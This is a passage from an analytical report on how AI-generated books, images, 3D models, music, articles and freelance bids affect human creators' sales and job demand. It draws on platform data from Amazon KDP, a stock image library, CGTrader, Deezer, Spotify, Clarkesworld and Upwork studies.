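Traditional publishers can refuse such books, though not always in time. In 2026 Hachette canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it. The German publisher Rowohlt later dropped its planned edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use. Publishers have reputations to protect and release a limited number of books each season, so one doubtful title matters to them. Amazon's self-publishing store adds hundreds of thousands of titles a month and has no editor choosing among them.

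Amazon instead relies on rules about disclosure and volume. Since September 2023 it has required authors to report AI-generated text, images and translations when they publish a book. The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content* quotes the definition of AI-generated content, which covers anything an AI tool created, even if the author edits it heavily afterward. Authors don't have to report what Amazon KDP calls "AI-assisted" work, in which they wrote the text themselves and used AI to suggest ideas, correct errors or polish the prose.

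Readers do not see these reports. When Amazon introduced the rule, it had no plans to identify AI books publicly, according to Publishers Weekly's *Amazon issues new AI guidelines for its KDP platform*. The rule appears not to have changed since 2023, despite claims that Amazon tightened it in 2026. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the current page with 94 archived copies and found the same wording in all of them.

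This secrecy limits what either study can show about disclosure. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that unlabeled AI novels may have an advantage because some readers would avoid them if they knew, but they could not test this in a store without labels. An author with a popular pen name might also use AI to satisfy fans who want the next book sooner, much as some famous authors use ghostwriters. Disclosure might make less difference to those readers.

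Amazon has made its upload limits much stricter. In September 2023 it limited each user to three new titles a day, although it said it had not yet seen a spike in publishing, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles*. Krass gives a later limit of ten a week, which Johns tries to reach. In September 2026 Amazon lowered the limit to two titles a week in each format, such as e-book or paperback, according to Holloway's *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (2026).

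An author at the new limit can publish 104 e-books a year, about half of Coral Hart's reported pace. The rule would slow her down if Amazon applies it to each person and not to each pen name. It does much less to limit the total number of e-books, because about 35,000 people publishing at the limit could supply all 300,000 that now come out each month, and a much larger group could do so at a slower rate.

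Chakrabarty and colleagues' data suggest that the growth is spread across many producers. Of 824 authors who had published an AI-heavy book, 311 published more books per month afterward than before. Of the 385 who later published more AI-heavy books, 287 increased their output. The most productive quarter of those 385 published 60.5% of these later AI-heavy books, and the other three quarters published almost 40%. Real output is probably more concentrated, because the researchers sampled titles and could not link pen names.

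Both studies' data end before the new limit took effect. If the limit works, the number of new titles should fall from late 2026, and revenue per human novel should recover most in the genres with the most AI books. Such a recovery would be better evidence of flooding than the decline, because Amazon changed the rule for all genres on the same date.

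## Evidence from image libraries, music streaming and online media

Neither study of Amazon had a comparison group of similar books that were not exposed to AI, so neither shows what authors would have earned without it. A large stock image library created such a group for images in December 2022, when it announced that it would accept AI images of some subjects but not others.

Other markets don't offer as clean a comparison, but creators in them earn money in different ways, which affects how much a flood of weak work can hurt them. A stock photographer earns a fixed amount each time a customer uses her picture, a 3D modeler earns part of a price that she sets, and a musician on a streaming service earns a share of a common pool of money. A science fiction writer has to get a magazine editor to accept her story.

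### Stock images

Most customers of the library that Goldberg and Lam studied are businesses, bloggers and journalists. They pay a monthly fee for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the net price of each image a customer uses. On a $30 plan for ten images, the artist receives $1 an image.

Because of copyright concerns, the library refuses AI images that show real brands or illustrate the news. A search for "Starbucks" should therefore return almost no AI images, while a search for "tennis ball" can return many. Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market and compared the 395 branded terms with the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before the announcement.

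Artists must label their AI images. Those who lie lose their accounts and all their images, and they have little to gain because every image costs the same. The labels are therefore probably more reliable than the detection software used in the book studies.

The library began accepting AI images six months after the announcement. The table shows how the ordinary markets changed from then on, relative to the branded ones.

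| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Artists uploading each month | +88% | −22% |
| New images each month | +119% | −20% |
| Sales, assuming images sell in the month of upload | +48% | −32% |
| Sales, assuming they sell over the following months | +13% | −34% |

Goldberg and Lam's introduction gives smaller rises than the table, 78% in images and 39% in total sales, because it reports differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. The table shows them as ordinary percentages.

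The table has two rows for sales because the data showed only whether an image had ever sold, not when, and 73% never had. The market's estimated growth shrinks from 48% to 13% when the assumption about timing changes, but artists who work without AI lose about a third of their sales either way. The loss came partly from fewer uploads and partly from each image becoming less likely to sell. Before the policy, about 24% of new images in the ordinary markets sold. The rate for images made without AI then fell by 5.6 percentage points.

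Human artists lost sales to AI images that were acceptable by the library's standards and had passed its reviewers. To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on older images to predict whether a picture would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that had not, the model ranked them correctly about 72% of the time. New images scored slightly higher after the policy, by 0.45 points on an average of 49.4. The score is based on what customers bought before the policy changed, so it would not reflect a fault that only AI images have.

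New images made without AI also scored slightly higher, and Goldberg and Lam infer that the weaker artists were leaving. In their data, however, sales of images made without AI became concentrated among fewer artists, which suggests that some artists with a substantial share of the market left as well.

Labels did not prevent the loss, because many customers bought AI-generated images even though they could identify them and filter them out. Readers in experiments marked down AI stories, but they were judging something they were supposed to enjoy. A blogger who needs a picture of a tennis ball for an article on knee injuries may not care who made it.

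Human artists began to withdraw before any AI images arrived. In the six months after the announcement, the number of artists uploading non-AI images fell by 16%, relative to the branded markets, and the number of such images fell by 14%. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* summarizes a study by Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang, who found that creators also became less active on a visual arts platform after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on another after it banned AI art. Fear of replacement was among the creators' main concerns.

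The early fall may also have come from customers generating their own images. Image generators became widely available in 2022, and a blogger who can generate a tennis ball doesn't need to license a picture of one. A picture of a real Starbucks is harder to replace this way, so the comparison with branded markets would count the lost sales as an effect of the library's policy, when they would really be due to managerial substitution outside the library. Goldberg and Lam think this is uncommon because customers come to the library for reliable sourcing and copyright. The growth in total sales supports their view for the later period, but total sales fell by about 11% in the first six months.

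Artists may also have moved from ordinary subjects, such as tennis balls, to branded ones, which would raise the comparison group's figures and exaggerate the loss. Goldberg and Lam tested for this by giving more weight to branded markets whose images were least like those in the ordinary markets, and the results were largely the same.

Sales of images made without AI fell more in crowded markets, by 38% for search terms that had more than 374 images before the policy and by 23% for those that had fewer. The library requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this legal hurdle helps human artists set their work apart. Production without AI did hold up better for pictures of people, falling by 17% compared with 23% for other subjects. But sales fell by nearly the same amount, 32% for pictures of people and 31% for other subjects, so the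 artists who kept producing them were not noticeably better paid for it.

### 3D models

AI models make up a much larger share of uploads than of sales on CGTrader, an online marketplace where game developers, architects and people with 3D printers buy 3D models. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI models accounted for 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue from June 2025 to May 2026. The purchase and revenue shares imply that AI models sold for roughly 40% of the price of other models on average.

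The most likely reason for the difference from stock images is that a 3D model has to work as well as look right. A file for a 3D printer must be watertight and correctly scaled, or the print fails. In CGTrader's survey of people who buy models for computer graphics, 20% had tried AI and found it not good enough, 7% used it only with heavy editing, and 5% said it worked well. Among those who buy models for printing, about 4% said it worked well. The bathroom model that GPT-5.5 produced in the Remote Labor Index had the same kind of fault, since it was misshapen although its picture was attractive.

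Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, concludes that virtually nobody will pay for AI models. The gap between AI's 17.6% share of uploads and its 2.6% share of purchases overstates how poorly these models sell, because it compares one year's uploads with purchases from the whole catalog, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than two million models. CGTrader reports that listings grew by 18.5%. If that describes the whole catalog, the year's new models made up about 16% of it by the end of the year, and the AI models among them a little under 3%. AI models would then have sold about as often as the average listing, though at lower prices. AI's share of purchases also rose during the year, from about 1% to about 3.5%.

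Sellers had a hard year even though few customers bought AI work. The number of models sold rose 5.1%, while the average price fell 9.7%. If that is the average price of models sold, total revenue fell by about 5% and revenue per listing by about 20%. The lowest-rated models had the steepest price cuts, and the pressure was greatest in categories that are easy to flood, such as furniture and food. Unless many sellers hid their use of AI, it can be only part of the cause, since people made more than four in five of the new models. CGTrader also has a commercial reason to reassure human designers, whose work brings in nearly all its revenue.

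CGTrader is still a counterexample to the idea that any flood of AI work will take a large share of sales. Until at least mid-2026, most buyers who needed a working 3D model did not consider an AI-made one good enough.

### AI music on Deezer

Deezer, a French streaming service, has used software since January 2025 to detect fully AI-generated tracks. These made up roughly 10% of daily uploads at the start, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Their share was 39% by January 2026 and more than 44% by April, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. In June, about 90,000 arrived each day, and their share exceeded 50% at its peak. The number was still just under 90,000 a day in October, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), a Deezer announcement.

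Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams and that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone faked the plays to collect royalties. Across the whole catalog, 8% of streams were fraudulent. If the 85% figure still holds, real listening to AI tracks makes up less than half a percent of all streams. AI tracks also account for at most about a third of fraudulent streams.

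Deezer's figures are poor evidence of what listeners would choose. The service keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its staff's playlists, and it says this is why AI music gets so few streams. Its software had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. Deezer also licenses this software to other companies, so it has an interest in presenting AI music as a serious problem that detection can solve.

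*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought they had none. These were two different groups of people, and a single track in a library of hundreds is a small share of anyone's listening, but the figures suggest that AI tracks reach people who have not knowingly chosen them.

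### How weak tracks draw on the pool

Under pro-rata payment, every play earns the same amount, whether the track is forgettable or loved. Suppose a service has $10 million to pay out and human artists' tracks get a billion plays. With no AI tracks, a musician with a million of those plays earns $10,000. The table shows what she earns if AI tracks add plays without attracting new subscribers.

| AI plays that the service pays for | Her income |
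|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| 20 million (about 2% of all plays) | $9,804 |
| 3 million, after the service removes the fraudulent 85% | $9,970 |
| 250 million (20% of all plays) | $8,000 |

By Deezer's figures, she is near the third row, so musicians there lose very little, as the company maintains. The last row could apply to a service that recommended AI tracks freely. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the number of tracks matters less than the incentives it creates, because faked plays can turn cheap uploads into royalties.

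Before 2024, an uploader could profit on Spotify without a hit, because 10,000 generated tracks with 100 plays each got as many plays in total as a musician with a million. That year, Spotify stopped paying for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, so the uploader now has to concentrate the plays on fewer tracks.

A musician's shrinking share of the pool can be hard to notice while the pool grows. Spotify's payments to the music industry rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, according to Music Week's *Spotify cleans up AI slop with more protections for real artists*. A musician could lose a tenth of her share over a few years and still be paid more.

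### Removing, demoting and labeling AI music

Deezer has gradually tightened its rules on AI music. It began labeling albums that contain AI tracks in June 2025, and it withholds payment for fraudulent plays. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks that had been used for fraud or not played for six months. By the end of 2026 it plans to let listeners remove AI music from their search results. In the 2026 survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. About half of the people who want labels may therefore be willing to listen to AI music.

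Spotify relies more on what artists disclose. Its 2025 policy encouraged but did not require them to report their use of AI, according to the music magazine Relix. In August 2026, Spotify began asking artists whether they are human, as Carman reported in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* (2026). Profiles that do not represent a real person get an "AI Persona" badge. Spotify says the badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made, so a real person who generates every song with AI could apparently go without one.

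Spotify keeps artists with the AI persona badge out of recommended playlists, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). This should protect human musicians from some of the competition, but it also gives owners of AI personas a good reason not to declare them. The stock image library dealt with the same problem by deleting the entire portfolio of anyone who lied.

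In October 2026, Spotify announced that it had stopped recommending more than 50 million "slop" and spam tracks over the past year and had deleted more than 75 million spam tracks (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). Spotify's definition of spam includes duplicate uploads and artificially short tracks, which people also make without AI, so these totals don't measure how much AI music there was.

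*Dream machine* reports that Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned AI music altogether in January 2026. Bandcamp pays artists per sale, so AI tracks there could not have taken a share of a shared royalty pool. The ban protects musicians mainly by keeping the shop trustworthy and easy to search.

### Cheap background music before AI

Cheap music crowded Spotify playlists before anyone could generate a song from a prompt, and the company's managers steered it there. The journalist Liz Pelly describes this in her book *Mood Machine* (2025), part of which appeared in *Harper's Magazine*. Through an internal program called Perfect Fit Content, Spotify licensed background music from production companies for less than it paid in ordinary royalties. The production companies typically paid musicians a flat fee for tracks that then appeared under made-up artist names.

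Pelly reports that managers encouraged Spotify's playlist editors to use these tracks and monitored how many they used. By 2023 the program supplied nearly all the music on more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz". Spotify has long denied creating fake artists.

A jazz pianist who lost her place on "Cocktail Jazz" this way would have faced managerial substitution, even if all she saw was a fall in plays. Upload limits and spam filters would not have helped her, because the commissioned tracks were few by Spotify's standards and were not spam. A few hundred tracks are enough to fill a playlist, so the total number on the service hardly matters here.

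The music was competent, and people made it. It succeeded because listeners don't pay much attention to a dinner playlist, and AI music would have the easiest time with listeners like that. Spotify's rule against recommending AI personas currently helps human musicians, but Spotify also saves money when background music costs less, and it could change the rule.

### Articles and videos online

AI probably writes about half of new articles on the open web. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025 through an AI detector. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), it reported that the AI share passed half in November 2024 and then leveled off. Its sample came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many paywalled news sites block, so the share among all articles is probably lower.

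Far fewer of these articles seem to reach readers. In a companion analysis, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Appearing in search results measures exposure, and neither analysis counted visits.

Unlike market flooding, managerial substitution can take paid work from writers even if nobody reads the AI output. Many company blogs exist mainly to attract search traffic, for example, and a firm that once paid a copywriter $150 a post may now generate its posts with AI.

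People do watch AI videos. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country in 2025, about 15,000 in all. It found that 278 of them posted only AI slop and had 63 billion views in total. Some of those views came from people swiping past, because since March 2025 YouTube has counted a view of a short clip as soon as it starts to play. YouTube also showed a new account 104 AI videos among its first 500 short clips.

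The people who make such videos treat each one as disposable. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) summarizes research on creators in China between 2023 and 2025. A typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week. Creators copied popular formats, tested variations, ran several accounts and dropped whatever failed. Some reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month. At 50 videos a week, that is 12 to 32 dollars a video, which would rarely pay for a day of filming.

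These figures do not measure what viewers would otherwise have done. Someone who spends ten minutes on videos of dancing pets may otherwise have watched a comedian's channel, or nothing at all. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, cites a study by Kim, Jin and Lee that addresses the question more directly. It found that creators lost viewers' attention to AI content, and that those who did not use AI themselves lost the most.

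### Clarkesworld closes its submissions

On February 20, 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories because too many of them came from chatbots. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had received about 700 genuine submissions and about 500 machine-written ones that month. In January he had rejected about 100 machine-written stories and banned their senders, and in a normal month before that, far fewer. *Clarkesworld* pays by the word and charges nothing to submit. Clarke traced much of the surge to websites and videos that promoted AI writing as an easy way to make money.

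The stories were too bad to be published, but rejecting them took up editors' time. If an editor needs five minutes to reject a story, 500 of them take about 42 hours, a full working week for one member of a small staff. For about three weeks, writers could not submit to one of the best-known markets in the field, although no reader had seen an AI story.

Clarke found no filter he liked. He considered AI detectors too unreliable. A submission fee would have put off the spammers, but also writers who couldn't afford it, particularly in poorer countries. Accepting stories only from people who had submitted before would have stopped the flood at once, but also shut out every new writer. He reopened in March with extra checks on incoming stories and continued to ban people who sent AI text.

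*Clarkesworld* closed to submissions only briefly, and afterward it published as many human stories as its budget allowed. Writers as a group therefore lost time and access rather than sales. The episode is still the clearest real case of congestion caused by output that was bad in every sense. Such output would have been harmless in a shop with good rankings, but an editor who promises to consider every story has no ranking system to hide the bad ones.

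### Why upload counts do not show displacement

CGTrader said in a press release, quoted by Tangermann, that "the upload numbers alone would suggest a takeover". Ranking these markets by AI's share of uploads would also give the wrong order for harm to human creators. AI images made up 36% of new images in the stock library after the policy changed, and artists working without AI lost about a third of their sales. AI tracks make up around half of the uploads to Deezer, but a human musician there probably loses well under 1% of her income.

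The difference comes from what happens after the upload. Deezer hides AI tracks from anyone who isn't looking for them, while the stock library shows AI images in ordinary searches unless the customer filters them out. The library's customers also found the images good enough, whereas most of CGTrader's customers did not think so of AI-generated 3D models. Upload counts don't measure whether customers see the work or find it good enough, and they can rise for reasons unrelated to audiences, such as a new scheme for faking plays.

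Counting new works can also miss displacement entirely. When a company writes its own blog posts with a chatbot, or a service fills a playlist with a few hundred cheap tracks, the number of new works may barely change. To measure the loss, a researcher needs sales or earnings data for human creators who faced competition from AI work and for similar creators who did not. Of the studies of images, music and online media, only Goldberg and Lam's has both, and its sales figures are estimates.

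The number of submissions measures the harm fairly directly when somebody has to examine each one. Clarke's workload grew with every story that arrived, however bad it was. Publishers, competition judges and the stock library's reviewers are in a similar position. The burden of checking falls on them, or on the creators who wait longer for an answer.

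## Evidence from freelance platforms

If a company that used to hire copywriters on a freelance platform starts writing its blog posts with a chatbot, the drop in its job posts appears in the platform's records. Those records are the best large-scale evidence on managerial substitution by small clients.

On Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, a client posts a job with a budget or an hourly rate, freelancers bid, and the client picks one. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes it as a spot market for short, clearly defined and usually remote projects. Because clients choose again with every job, a change in what they want shows up within months.

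### Writing jobs after ChatGPT

Job posts also rise and fall with the economy, so researchers have used difference-in-differences to compare work that a chatbot can do with work it mostly can't, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied almost 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global platform. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for, then compared an exposed group (writing, software and engineering) with a group they call "manual-intensive" (data entry, audio services and video services). They ran a similar test on image work, using the release dates of the first popular image generators.

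Based on the study's averages, writing posts fell by about 39% after ChatGPT's release, while posts in the comparison group fell by about 12%. If writing had followed the comparison group, 88 of every 100 posts would have remained, but only 61 did, which is 30% fewer than expected. The first column of the table is calculated from these averages, and the second gives the study's own estimates.

| Kind of work | Change in posts | Change relative to the comparison group |
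|---|---|---|
| Writing | −39% | −30% |
| Software, app and web development | −30% | −21% |
| Engineering | −21% | −10% |
| Graphic design | −30% | −18% |
| 3D modeling | −27% | −16% |

The study's best-known figure, a 21% fall in "automation-prone" job posts, averages writing with software and engineering, so the 30% fall for writing alone is more relevant to creative workers.

The estimate depends on the comparison group. Data entry posts fell by about 21%, while audio and video posts fell by only about 7%. Writing posts therefore fell by about 22% relative to data entry and by about 34% relative to audio and video. Chatbots can do some data entry, so the 34% figure may be closer to the truth. Audio and video editing are also creative work, so the study partly compares one group of creative freelancers with another.

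A separate test supports the view that ChatGPT caused the decline in posts. Demirci and colleagues measured how often people searched Google for "ChatGPT" together with each kind of work. Posts fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in those searches.

### Why the best-known estimate looks so small

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the work histories of about 92,500 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing, editing or proofreading had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less compared with freelancers in less exposed occupations.

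A 2% loss seems hard to reconcile with a 30% fall in posts. One reason for the gap is how the study handles months without work, which are the majority. Suppose 18 of 100 writers start one job each in a typical month, and later only 16 do, an 11% fall in jobs. Because so many monthly counts are zero, Hui and colleagues put each count through a formula that works roughly like a logarithm but leaves 0 as 0. It turns 1 into about 0.88. The average falls from 0.159 to 0.141, and that drop of 0.018 counts as a fall of about 2% under this method.

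The study's more detailed results, taken together, suggest that writers actually started roughly 14% fewer jobs. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about 10% of the earlier rate, and writers who did find work started about 4.7% fewer jobs. The 5.2% fall in earnings comes from the same method, so it isn't an exact percentage either.

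The sample may also miss some losses, because Hui and colleagues collected the profiles in April 2023, after some freelancers may already have closed their accounts.

### Good ratings were no protection

Hui and colleagues found that better and more experienced writers were not protected, even though one might expect them to keep their clients if AI output is worse than a professional's. The study used six measures of quality and experience, including past earnings, hourly rate and Upwork's "top rated" badge. Writers with the badge lost more jobs and income than those without it, while most of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. After the release of image generators, designers with above-average past earnings lost about 7% of their jobs and 14% of their income, by the same imperfect measure.

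That result makes sense if clients only wanted work that was good enough, because a superb writer would then be no safer than a competent one. The result may also arise partly because busy freelancers have more jobs to lose in any month than those who get one job a year.

Demand for freelance work fell most for small jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) reports that Teutloff and co-authors found the sharpest falls in short-term jobs that AI could do instead. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern by price. It divided one platform's job posts into many small markets and compared those most exposed to language models with the rest. Posts fell by about 26% in exposed markets with low budgets and by about 17% in those with high budgets. A client risks less by accepting weaker text for a $50 product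 description than for a $5,000 report.

Freelancers often get their first client review from these small jobs. According to the literature review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, demand for novices on online platforms fell even in work where AI helps people more than it replaces them.

### The disagreement over image work

Demirci and colleagues found that posts for image work fell by 17% overall, and Hui and colleagues found losses for designers similar to those for writers. Liu and colleagues found no significant change. Posts for image work barely changed between the arrival of public image generators in July 2022 and November of that year. After ChatGPT's release, they were about 5% lower than posts in the comparison markets, a difference that could be due to chance.

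The margin of error around the 5% figure runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 1%. The result therefore conflicts with a 17% fall but is consistent with a smaller one.

The difference could come from the periods the studies cover. Liu and colleagues' first test includes only a few months after the generators appeared, while Demirci and colleagues followed image posts until July 2023. The comparison groups also differ, with Liu and colleagues using the work least exposed to language models and Demirci and colleagues using data entry, audio and video.

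Liu and colleagues concluded that the image tools of the time were not powerful or general enough to affect many kinds of work. The early evidence of losses is therefore weaker for illustrators than for writers. Image generators have improved greatly since then, so the absence of an effect in 2022 is a poor guide to 2026.

### Upwork's figures up to 2026

The early studies stop in 2023. The most recent evidence comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a November report by three OpenAI employees and three Upwork employees. It compares client requests on Upwork with what people do in a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations.

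Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only about 1.3% of Upwork posts. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. Posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the overall market.

A category that grew relative to a shrinking market may not have grown in absolute terms. If posts overall fell by a quarter over those two years, video posts would have stayed level, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1, and content-writing posts would have fallen by more than half.

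The report also gives each category's share of posts in the first half of 2026 and its change from a year earlier. The table shows some of the creative categories, with earlier shares and relative changes calculated from those figures.

| Category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
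| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| 3D modeling and CAD | 1.30% | 1.34% | +3% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Illustrators lost share while graphic designers kept almost all of theirs, possibly because an illustration is often a single picture, which an image generator can supply, while a designer may have to deliver a set of files that match a brand and meet a printer's requirements. The 3D figure is consistent with CGTrader's evidence that most customers did not find AI models good enough.

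In 43 of the 63 categories of work, heavy ChatGPT use went with a falling share of client demand on Upwork, or light use with a rising share. Another 14 lost share despite relatively light ChatGPT use, so something else must have reduced their share. The remaining six gained share despite heavy use.

Chin and colleagues call their evidence descriptive and acknowledge that it can establish little about substitution. The report has no unaffected comparison group, and its conversations and job posts come from different people. Both companies also have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers complement each other, since one sells the AI and the other earns money from freelance work. The fall in writing work runs against Upwork's interest, which makes that finding more credible.

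The report's more encouraging finding is that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for jobs that involved AI than for other jobs in the same category and month. But clients offered only about 1.5% more per hour for such work, and freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours, so the projects were mainly bigger. Many of them also had little to do with illustration or fiction, since the largest group of tasks was building chatbots and machine-learning models.

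### Where the missing jobs went

None of these studies observed a client using AI in place of a freelancer. Liu and colleagues had no data on which clients or freelancers used ChatGPT. They did rule out a seasonal dip, by running the same analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, which showed no effect. But a missing writing job could still have several explanations:

- The client generated the text, which is managerial substitution.
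- An employee wrote it with a chatbot's help, which is also substitution as far as the freelancer is concerned.
- The client went back to a trusted freelancer and paid her outside the platform, in which case she lost nothing.
- The client stopped publishing the blog, perhaps because AI articles had taken its readers. That would be an effect of market flooding.

Hui and colleagues doubt that much of the work moved to other platforms or offline. They cite evidence from 2017 that few freelancers work on several platforms and that clients seldom replace online hiring with offline hiring. That evidence predates chatbots that clients could use instead of hiring a freelancer.

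Also, not every post leads to a paid job. In Demirci and colleagues' data, clients awarded as few as a quarter of the posts. If that rate stayed the same, 100 fewer posts would mean about 25 fewer paid jobs.

A drop in job posts doesn't show how good the AI replacement was. A client may have accepted a weak article from a chatbot, or the chatbot may have written one as good as a freelancer's. Ratings don't show this either, because a client who doesn't hire a freelancer leaves no review.

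If most clients had been disappointed with AI output, they should have gone back to hiring writers, and writing posts should have recovered. Liu and colleagues considered such a U-shaped path possible in 2023. Instead, content writing lost almost a third of its remaining share of Upwork posts between 2025 and 2026. The simplest reading is that most clients found the output good enough, either at first or as models improved. Some may also have misjudged it without noticing, as an editor might if readers left slowly.

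A platform's totals can hold steady while its writers lose work. A study of 312,143 freelancers described by Knowledge at Wharton found that total earnings and contracts were stable after ChatGPT's release. However, many new freelancers joined, and those already on the platform submitted 51–62% fewer bids. When more people share the same total, average earnings fall. Clients can also spend less on writing and more on other work without changing the total.

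### More bids for fewer jobs

Market flooding can also happen inside a freelance market, when each job attracts more applications than a client can read. Liu and colleagues found that competition increased in exposed markets other than programming, where posts fell by 18–20%, depending on how they separated exposed from other work, and the average job attracted 9–14% more bids. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* also reports stronger competition among freelancers. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi, who also reported growing competition. On Freelancer.com, the average project received 54 bids in 2025, 8% more than the year before.

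AI makes bids quicker to write, as it does books, and this can stop a good cover letter from helping clients identify good freelancers. Suppose a job attracts 50 bids, 10 of them from freelancers who would do the job well. Tailoring a letter to the client's brief takes an hour, so only 8 of the good bidders and 4 of the others do it. A client who picks at random from the 12 tailored letters gets a good freelancer two times out of three. If a chatbot tailors all 50 letters in seconds, the same client gets a good one only one time in five. For each good bidder who used to write a tailored letter, the chance of being hired falls from 1 in 12 to 1 in 50.

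A sensible client would stop relying on letters and look at reviews and prices instead. That would help established freelancers and harm newcomers, who have no reviews and would have to compete on price. Liu and colleagues found that about 13% fewer new freelancers joined the exposed markets, but the shortage of jobs could explain the drop even if AI-written letters had no effect.

More bids per job are ambiguous evidence of flooding, because bids per job also rise when clients post fewer jobs and the same writers compete for them, even if people write every bid by hand. The Wharton study found a steep fall in bids from established freelancers, which is evidence against the idea that everyone uses AI to apply for everything.

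AI agents could eventually bid for freelance jobs themselves. Chiu and colleagues simulated a freelance market in which all the workers were language models. When the agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they kept driving prices down by undercutting one another and spent less time improving their skills. Because one agent could take several jobs at once, a few agents with good reputations won most of the work, especially when all the jobs were of one kind. No people took part, so the simulation can't show how human freelancers would fare against such agents.

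### Paid to repair AI output

Some clients who tried AI have returned to freelancers for help. The *Guardian* reported in 2026 that listings for correcting AI work on Freelancer.com rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. Graphic design was the most common category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Among other platforms, Upwork reported a 70% rise in such jobs over a year, and Fiverr said that searches for "AI cleanup" had grown more than 20-fold since 2023.

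These increases start from a low base. If the 10,760 listings cover the whole period, they average about 1,000 a month. The platform that Demirci and colleagues studied had more than 50,000 posts a month in 2021–2023, so if Freelancer.com is of similar size, repair work is about 2% of its listings. Freelancer.com also counted posts containing phrases such as "AI error" and "AI hallucination", which could include repairs to software or business reports.

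Repairing AI output can pay poorly because clients underestimate the work. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, turned down an offer of about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI illustrations for a children's book. The client expected each to take about 15 minutes. The offer came to roughly $36 an illustration, enough for a little over half an hour at his rate of $65 an hour. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck of about 100 images, fixing errors such as extra fingers and two left feet. At the $36 an image offered to Van Linda, that work would pay $12–18 an hour.

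The price may also reflect how people value the task. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on ongoing interviews with freelancers, who say that clients generate routine work themselves and then pay less for corrections than they once paid for original work. Rajpal argues that clients treat correcting the work as something almost anyone can do, although finding a mistake in fluent text can take more skill than writing a correct sentence.

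Translators went through this earlier, as machine translation improved and agencies increasingly hired them for "post-editing", which means checking and correcting a machine's draft. Agencies pay less for post-editing than for translation from scratch, even though fluent but wrong text can take more care to fix. Translators at least have professional associations that publish guidance on rates, which most online freelancers lack.

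Repair work only partly replaces the commission the illustrator lost, and it can be a worse job. It is also evidence that some clients misjudged what AI could do for them, since they had to pay twice. Matt Barrie, the chief executive of Freelancer.com, says the requests often come from small companies that lose what they saved on the first draft in the time needed to make it usable. But how common such mistakes are can't be measured from the listings, because a client who is content with a flawed picture never posts a repair job.

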